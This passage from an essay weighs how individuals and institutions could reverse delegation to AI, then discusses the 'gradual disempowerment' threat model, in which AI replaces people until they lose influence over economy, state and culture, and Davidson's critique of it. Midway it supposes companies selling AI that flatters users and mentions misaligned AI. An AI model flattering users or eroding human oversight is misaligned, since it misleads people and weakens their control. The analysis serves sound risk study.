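Zhou describes a change that her own endoscopy unit reversed easily, as small steps are supposed to allow. The unit tried an AI system for three months, during which doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with it and 41.8% without. The unit didn't continue with the system. The doctors had never stopped doing the examinations themselves, so they had little to relearn.

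Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut more than 40 customer service jobs in 2025 and brought in an AI voice bot, but calls increased, according to Quartz (2026). The bank offered overtime and told team leaders to answer the phones, according to an account quoted by Inc. Arabia. It then reversed the cuts and publicly admitted that it had been wrong to call the roles redundant. The bank needed only a few dozen people, and its staff still knew how to do the job. If it had waited two years, it would have had to recruit and train new staff.

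Ford took much longer. GoAuto reports that over three years the company brought back, hired or promoted around 350 veteran engineers because AI and automated checks hadn't delivered the quality it expected. CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short* adds that 900 AI cameras had missed defects that experienced engineers caught. In June 2026 Ford came top among mass-market brands in J.D. Power's study of new-car quality for the first time in 16 years. The engineers may deserve much of the credit, although a car company changes many other things in three years.

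Ford kept its AI. The veterans now retrain it and teach younger staff, so the company recovered the expertise without taking back everything it had delegated. This worked because people with the expertise were still around. A company that relied on automated checks for thirty years would find few veterans to hire and nobody to train new experts.

The bank and Ford reversed course because the failures were easy to see in phone queues and faulty cars. If the housing office's system makes good decisions for ten years while everyone forgets how to make them, the office will have no such warning until it needs its caseworkers.

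### What it costs to keep the way back open

After the Polish study, experts recommended doing some of the work without AI, according to The Decoder. But the Polish doctors were already doing part of their work unaided, and their detection rate still fell. Practice may not be enough unless somebody also measures people's performance and tells them when it drops.

Practising without AI can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. If that difference holds in everyday work, a clinic that does one examination in ten without AI will find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per thousand. Some studies of everyday work found no benefit from AI. If the clinic gets no benefit either, practising without AI does patients no harm, but the clinic has little reason to use AI.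 Ana has less to lose, since she could do her own accounts every third month and give up only an evening.

An institution can also keep some of its staff. Suppose the housing office keeps two of its ten caseworkers, and each caseworker can train two more in six months. The office would have six after half a year and could have all ten back within a year. If it kept nobody, it would have no one to start the training. The office would have to pay two salaries for work that the AI does more cheaply, and the two caseworkers would have to decide real cases regularly to keep their skills. They will also retire eventually, so the office would have to hire beginners it doesn't otherwise need. IBM may have recognized this need. Quartz reports that the company planned to triple its entry-level hiring in the US in 2026, after an AI system for human resources had handled about 94% of requests but couldn't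 resolve the rest.

Practice and spare staff don't show whether an institution, or Ana, could undo everything at once. To find out, they need to rehearse it. Ana could switch the assistant off completely for a week and see what breaks. She might find that her sister's assistant can no longer reach her, or that her dentist's name is stored only in her own assistant.

Ordinary work is a poor substitute for such a test. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI but differ in what they can do alone. Its results suggest that contests that forbid AI identify those who kept their skill. People's own impressions are unreliable too, and sometimes people underestimate themselves. The students in Contractor and Reyes' experiment thought they had got about 37% of the second test right,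 when they had got 51%. Ana might likewise wrongly believe that she could never manage alone.

A rehearsal causes mistakes and delays, and in the housing office the applicants would bear much of the harm. The office could hold it in a quiet month and run the AI in the background to catch serious errors, but would then learn less about how staff would cope in a busy one. A short rehearsal can also mislead. Ana will be slow and irritable in the first week because she is out of practice, and may conclude that her old life was worse than it was. She would do better to rehearse for a month and judge by the last week.

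The remaining remedy is to make permissions lapse unless somebody renews them. The default matters because, as Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit explain, a presumption lets people act without full information by carrying on in the presumed way until something shows that they should stop. An ordinary app permission works as a presumption in favour of continuing, so if Ana never thinks about it, the assistant keeps managing her budget indefinitely. If the permission lapses every January and she doesn't think about it, control of the budget returns to her.

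That protects her only if she can still do the budget. If she has forgotten how, or is in hospital that January, the lapse leaves her bills unpaid, so she needs a few weeks' warning and someone who can renew for her. Renewals also take time, and people soon learn to press "renew all" without reading. A lapse doesn't help if her values have changed, because she will gladly renew.

Ana could instead let the assistant keep the budget for another year only if she has done one month's accounts herself in the past twelve months. That decision would depend less on her mood in January. The rule will sometimes be a nuisance for no good reason, such as in a year when she is ill or has a new baby. The housing office could apply the same rule to a month of casework, but the burden would be much greater, and an office competing with others that skipped the exercise might not be able to sustain it.

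## When many people and institutions take the steps at once

Ana can keep doing her own accounts, but if most customers let an assistant deal with the bank, the bank may close her branch. She would then no longer be able to talk to a person there, although she never chose to give that up.

### The railway to Ithaca

In 1966 the American economist Alfred Kahn published an essay, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", prompted by the loss of the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The trains ran in all weather, but when the weather was good many people drove or took the bus or the plane, and the railway eventually ended the service because it earned too little. Each traveller had chosen sensibly for each journey, and no single journey put the service at risk. But the company had to make one large decision, whether to keep the trains, based on thousands of these choices combined.

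Kahn suggested asking how much each person would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. Judging by his own case, he thought the answer was more than people spent on it. Suppose that 20,000 people each spend $10 a year on the train, and that it costs $400,000 a year to run. It takes in $200,000 and closes. If each of them would have pledged $30 to be sure of a train in a snowstorm, the service was worth $600,000 to them, and they have lost something worth more than it cost. They had no chance to make that pledge, because the railway sold journeys one at a time. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes Kahn's warning that people can lose out in this way when a market offers them only one small purchase at a time.

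He also observed that choosing one option over another is partly a vote to abolish the other, though the person choosing assumes it will still be there next time. Patients who let an AI assistant book their appointments may assume the clinic will always have a receptionist, but once most patients book this way, the clinic has little reason to employ one.

Some of these closures are justified. If people would have pledged only $15 each, the trains were worth $300,000 to them, which is less than they cost, so ending the service was right. The same will be true of many jobs that AI takes over. Kahn argues that we can't tell from people's separate choices whether a closure is justified.

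### The harmless torturers

One traveller's ticket might have saved the railway to Ithaca, but in a case the British philosopher Derek Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), nobody's contribution makes a noticeable difference. A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each torturer turns the switch a thousand times on a device that hurts his victim. No single turn makes the pain noticeably worse, but by the end it is severe. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand devices. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

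Parfit thought the torturers still act wrongly. Perhaps an effect too small to notice can still be a harm, or an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. The self-torturer's puzzle has the same structure, except that he turns the dial and feels the pain himself.

Unlike a torturer, an accountant who delegates work to AI so she can get home for dinner does some good and means no harm. If she alone stopped, she would lose her evenings and change almost nothing else. But she can't infer from this that the total effect of everyone's delegation is also small.

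### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the total could be very large. They call the danger gradual disempowerment: people lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them bit by bit, without any sudden takeover. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present.
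2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people's labour, taxes and cooperation.
3. As AI gets better at the work, institutions replace people with it, and competition pushes others to follow.
4. Votes and purchases then count for less, and institutions no longer depend on people's cooperation.
5. A loss of influence in one area leads to losses in the others.
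6. Eventually people can no longer reverse the change.

The dependence in the second step is easy to overlook because no constitution mentions it. A government that wants to evict thousands of families needs clerks to prepare the orders and police to carry them out, and if enough of them refuse, it has to reconsider. If AI systems did both jobs as instructed, the families would lose a protection they may not have known they had. This could happen without anyone building an AI that deceives people or seeks power.

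An insurer might hand its claims to AI, cut its prices and win customers. Early adopters like this gain power at first, so their competitors copy them, according to *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Later, if a company's directors overrule the AI's business strategy, the share price may collapse because the AI's strategy was better. Meanwhile, fewer people earn wages, so companies earn less from selling to workers and more from selling to each other and to their owners. Workers' preferences then have less effect on what companies produce.

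*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a model in which competition drives firms to automate more than is good even for the firms themselves. A firm that lays off its workers saves money, but those workers then buy less, and most of that loss falls on other firms. In an invented sector of 20 identical firms, suppose each firm can save 8 by automating, after paying for the AI, but its workers' lost spending costs the sector 12 in profits, shared equally. The firm's own share of that loss is 0.6, so it gains 7.4 by automating, whatever the others do. If all 20 automate, each saves 8 but loses 12, leaving it 4 worse off, and the workers lose their wages too. A single company that owned the whole sector would bear the full loss of 12, so it would keep its staff. In the model, the problem is therefore worst in industries with many competitors. The model assumes that laid-off workers don't fully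 replace their income, and it leaves out anything that might change over time, such as new kinds of jobs.

In government, the housing office might replace its caseworkers with AI, then the tax office its inspectors, then a ministry the lawyers who draft its bills. Each replacement saves money. After some years, ministers depend on AI to tell them what the law is and what would happen if they changed it, and a strike by public servants would stop nothing. The government also gets less of its revenue from taxes on wages. *Position* (2026), a proposal for a tax on AI use, compares such a government with those that live off oil and so have less reason to look after their citizens. The paper exaggerates when it describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Saudis and Omanis are fairly well off but have little say in how they are governed, which is closer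 to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway also has plenty of oil but is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil.

In culture, a media company might use AI to make serials that people find hard to stop watching. Its rivals do the same, and human writers find it harder to earn a living. People's tastes adapt to what is on offer, and their opinions may too, including those about how much to leave to AI. Until now, ways of life that left people unable to work have tended to lose out to others, but they would be at less of a disadvantage in an economy that didn't need people's work. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as where the problem starts, because people get from it the values they use to govern everything else.

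### Whether the losses feed each other

Companies that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that no longer needs those workers' taxes may agree. How much this adds depends on how strongly the three areas are linked. Suppose that replacing people directly costs them 3 points of influence in each area, and that every point lost in one area then costs r points in each of the other two. Each area loses 3 points, then 3 × 2r, then 3 × (2r)², and so on. If r is positive but below 0.5, the total loss in each area is

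3 / (1 − 2r)

The total loss is 3.75 points if r is 0.1, and 15 points if r is 0.4. If r is 0.5 or more, the losses continue until there is no influence left to lose. But r could also be negative. People who lose their jobs might vote for stricter laws, so a loss in the economy would lead to a gain in the state. The formula still works for small negative values, and at r = −0.25 the total loss is 2 points, less than the direct loss.

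In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson criticises the argument. In the discussion below it, one of Kulveit's co-authors wrote that close links between the three areas could easily make them all decline. Davidson asked why the areas wouldn't instead keep each other serving people, since they start out doing so. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse. They depict a society heading for catastrophe with no serious opposition, whereas he expects people to organise, quarrel and fight back, so that the trend might split or reverse.

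History supports Jedlička, but much of the opposition he has in mind is strong because institutions depend on people, and AI would remove that dependence. Bus drivers can win a strike because the buses stop. If the buses drove themselves, the drivers could still march and vote, but they would lose their most effective way to apply pressure. So r, which nobody has measured, might be negative in the early years, while institutions still need people, and turn positive later.

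### What Ana can't undo alone

Ana's steps mostly affected Ana, but when a whole society delegates decisions to AI, the steps also affect people who took none of them, like the patient who wants to speak to a receptionist. Even if she refused every AI feature on her phone, a machine could still decide whether she gets a flat.

Competition also penalises anyone who stops. If Ana takes back her salary negotiations at step 8, she may have to bargain against her employer's AI. Sharma and colleagues, who studied conversations with Claude, expect people to compete first against teams of humans and AI systems, and only later against AI systems working alone. Such a team may win a contract because it works faster, even if its work fits people's values less well. A newspaper whose editors read every article before publication may lose readers to one whose editors don't.

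Going back is harder too. Suppose the housing office rehires all ten of its caseworkers and trains them well. By then, landlords and applicants have AI assistants of their own, which send five times as many enquiries and appeals. Ten caseworkers are no longer enough, and the office can't bring the workload back down to what it was.

### Whether a society can face Paul's problem

A society has no experiences of its own, so the half of Paul's problem that concerns not knowing what a new experience will be like applies only to its members. But many of them may be transformed because of steps that other people took, and a parliament deciding on their behalf knows even less than they do about what that will be like for each of them.

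The other half, about changing values, carries over better. Voters judge their institutions by the values they hold at the time, so later voters may judge the handover by values that AI helped to form, as Ana did at step 10.

A society can also change its values without anybody changing their mind. Suppose that every adult today wants elected politicians to make the law, and that everyone who grows up with AI would rather leave it to AI. In sixty years the majority will have reversed, although no individual has undergone a transformation. Nobody then has to choose between her earlier and her later self. The difficulty is a political one, about how much one generation may settle for the next. (Davidson thinks that people may live much longer in such a future, which would slow this kind of change.)

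In some ways a society is better placed than Ana. It can settle a question by a fair vote even if nobody knows how the result will feel, and it can protect a minority's rights whatever the majority comes to want. It can also let one region hand over its public services while another waits, whereas Ana can't both make the change and hold back to see how it turns out. The waiting region would keep people who know the old arrangement and still hold the old values, but without some protection from competition it would soon have to change too.

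So Paul's problem doesn't apply to a society as such, but a similar one does, because the people who eventually judge the handover may share neither the experience nor the values of those who began it.

### AI that does what people want

Davidson finds gradual disempowerment most convincing when AI is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't do what people want, or when it leaves a few people with most of the power. If each person had a truthful AI assistant that pursued her interests, it could tell her where society was heading and speak up for her in politics. Handing decisions to it might then increase her control, much as hiring a good lawyer does. Davidson compares people who insist on deciding everything themselves to a ten-year-old making big decisions.

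In the discussion under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit replied that it matters whom the AI is aligned to. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the country is heading toward dictatorship. Kulveit also doubted that people with formal authority will keep actual power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer has any say in how much it collects. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals.

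Another commenter pointed out that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. If politicians and company directors cling to power as hard as the Stuarts did, Davidson is right that they won't just drift out of it. But the monarchy also shows that a title can long outlast the power that went with it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws the same distinction between formal authority and real influence. It adds that dependence on AI need not disempower anyone, and that a loss is permanent only if people have no realistic way to recover what they lost.

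Another limit is that loyalty to each person doesn't by itself solve a problem that people create together. If every traveller in Ithaca had owned a perfectly loyal assistant that arranged each journey as she wished, the assistants would have booked the car in June and the train in January, and the railway would still have closed. But the assistants could also have asked 20,000 people what they would pledge and collected the money, which would hardly have been practical for people to do in the 1960s. Whether they did so would have depended on whether anybody asked them to, or built them to suggest it.

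Davidson also made the best case he could for the other side. Companies might sell AI that flatters its users, because people prefer it to AI that tells them hard truths, and people might adopt beliefs that justify whatever keeps them competitive. He found this more convincing than he had expected. He still guesses that an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power after the technical problem of alignment has been solved.

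That is some comfort to the people who would hold the power, but it makes less difference to Ana, who would have lost her influence either way.

### Owners and taxpayers

Davidson argues that people will still own the companies, the land and the computers even if nobody earns wages. AI can invest for them, and governments can tax whatever AI earns. So he expects wealth to become more concentrated, but does not expect humans to lose all of it. He suggests that the state could give everyone a sum of money from taxes on AI and require them to invest it and live off the returns. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal means to a similar end, corporations that AI systems run and people own, but accepts that other kinds of disempowerment need political remedies.

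Kulveit answers that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Davidson replies that this is already true. But someone who loses her savings while she can still work is in trouble for a few years, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing to live on. If nearly everyone lived off investments and public payments, they would be in the pensioner's position and would depend on a government that no longer needed their work.

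Ownership is a good answer to the fear that people will become poor, but a weaker one to the fear that they will lose influence. A shareholder with a small stake gets her dividend but has almost no say in what the company does.

### Time to correct mistakes

A gradual change leaves time to respond, possibly a lot. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that adoption lags decades behind invention where mistakes endanger lives.

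They write that slowing down can give people valuable time, but that existing institutions need serious reform. They add that protecting the status quo for its own sake will also block improvements, such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They would rather use the time to make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

Davidson likewise thinks people will understand gradual disempowerment better once it begins, and will have powerful AI to help them respond. This is a strong objection to taking drastic action now on the basis of a forecast. A society is also better than Ana at noticing slow changes, because it has statisticians, historians and opposition parties.

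But adoption isn't slow everywhere. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research led by AI rose from under 1% to about a quarter in six months. Delays also come largely from people, such as the regulator who wants another trial and the doctor who won't sign off. If their employers replace them with AI for being slow, later steps will meet less resistance than earlier ones did, so present delays are an uncertain guide to future ones.

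### Has human influence already fallen?

The argument that AI could gradually disempower people relies more on incentives, models and historical comparisons than on any measured loss of influence. *The AI Layoff Trap* shows what firms would do under certain assumptions, and the oil states used as a comparison stopped depending on taxpayers because of oil revenue rather than AI.

*Memetic Capture* goes further and asserts that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics, shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions. The work it cites dates from 2014, which is too early to have established most of these claims. Sharma and colleagues do have data, but only about individual conversations, and a person can take bad advice from a chatbot about her marriage without losing any influence over her government.

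It is also hard to say how much influence people had before AI. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the outcomes of 1,779 US policy issues from 1981 to 2002 with what different groups wanted. When most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, they generally lost. Other researchers dispute how to read these results, but the results count against the first step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, that institutions serve people fairly well now. They also mean that a researcher who found that ordinary citizens had little influence in 2026 couldn't assume AI was the cause.

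The evidence therefore supports taking the mechanism seriously, but it doesn't show that AI has already reduced people's influence over a whole economy, state or culture.

### Measuring a whole sector

80,000 Hours lists better measurement among the remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose. Researchers could track how much of national income and tax revenue comes from wages, or how often officials overturn AI systems' decisions and whether those reversals stand. They should track these across whole sectors, because each organisation can look safe when the sector isn't.

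Suppose a country has fifty housing offices, each of which needs ten caseworkers to run without AI but keeps only two. Every office plans to borrow the other eight from its neighbours in an emergency. This works if one office's system fails, but if all fifty use the same model and it fails everywhere, there are only 100 caseworkers for 500 posts, enough to run ten offices. Inspectors who assess the offices one at a time could approve every plan without noticing the shortage.

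Any such measure can mislead. An office could raise its score by having a clerk click "approve" on every decision and counting them all as human. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale of human influence from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that a single number doesn't show who has the influence and that people must judge which kinds matter. A country where one family controls all the AI could get a high score.

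### Deciding on the whole together

Kahn's test suggests asking people the large question directly, which nobody did in Ithaca. A parliament or a citizens' assembly could ask which decisions should stay with people even if AI would decide better. Voters might keep criminal sentencing for people and leave traffic lights to AI. 80,000 Hours accepts that people might one day choose to live under benevolent AI systems and flourish, but worries more about a society that ends up there unintentionally.

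Such a vote has the same weakness as Ana's decision on the first day, because nobody can describe the endpoint well and the voters haven't experienced it. Voting on limits, and voting again every ten years or so, is easier than voting on a destination. Later voters will have more experience, but AI may also have shaped their values, so they should see the earlier voters' reasons as well as the result. They should also hear about the harm a limit can do, such as deaths that may result when people keep a task that AI does more safely.

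Limits then have to apply to everyone. In the invented sector of 20 firms, firms would break a promise not to automate, because each gains 7.4 by doing so. Each firm that automates imposes a loss of 11.4 on the others. If the government charged it that amount, automating would leave it 4 worse off, so it would keep its workers. If the AI later improved so that automating saved 13 instead of 8, the firm would automate, because it would gain 1 even after paying the charge. That would be better for the firms as a group, but not necessarily for the workers, because the charge doesn't cover their lost wages. *Position* urges governments to tax AI while they still have a reason to care about citizens, which fits the worry that opposition will be strongest early on.

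This is harder between countries, because firms can move and no government can tax its rivals. Davidson thinks leaders could manage it, since only a few states and companies are at the frontier of AI. One obstacle he describes is that each country would need to check that the other's AI will keep to the agreement, but neither may want a foreign inspector looking through its training data. Another is that an authority strong enough to enforce limits on everybody would itself hold a great deal of power.

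Shared limits are familiar within a single country. Sunday closing laws, for example, let each shopkeeper take a day off without losing customers to the shop next door. A law could also require each of the fifty housing offices to keep four caseworkers and have them decide one month's cases every year without AI. An office would find this hard to do alone, but if all of them did it, 200 people would still know how to do the work.
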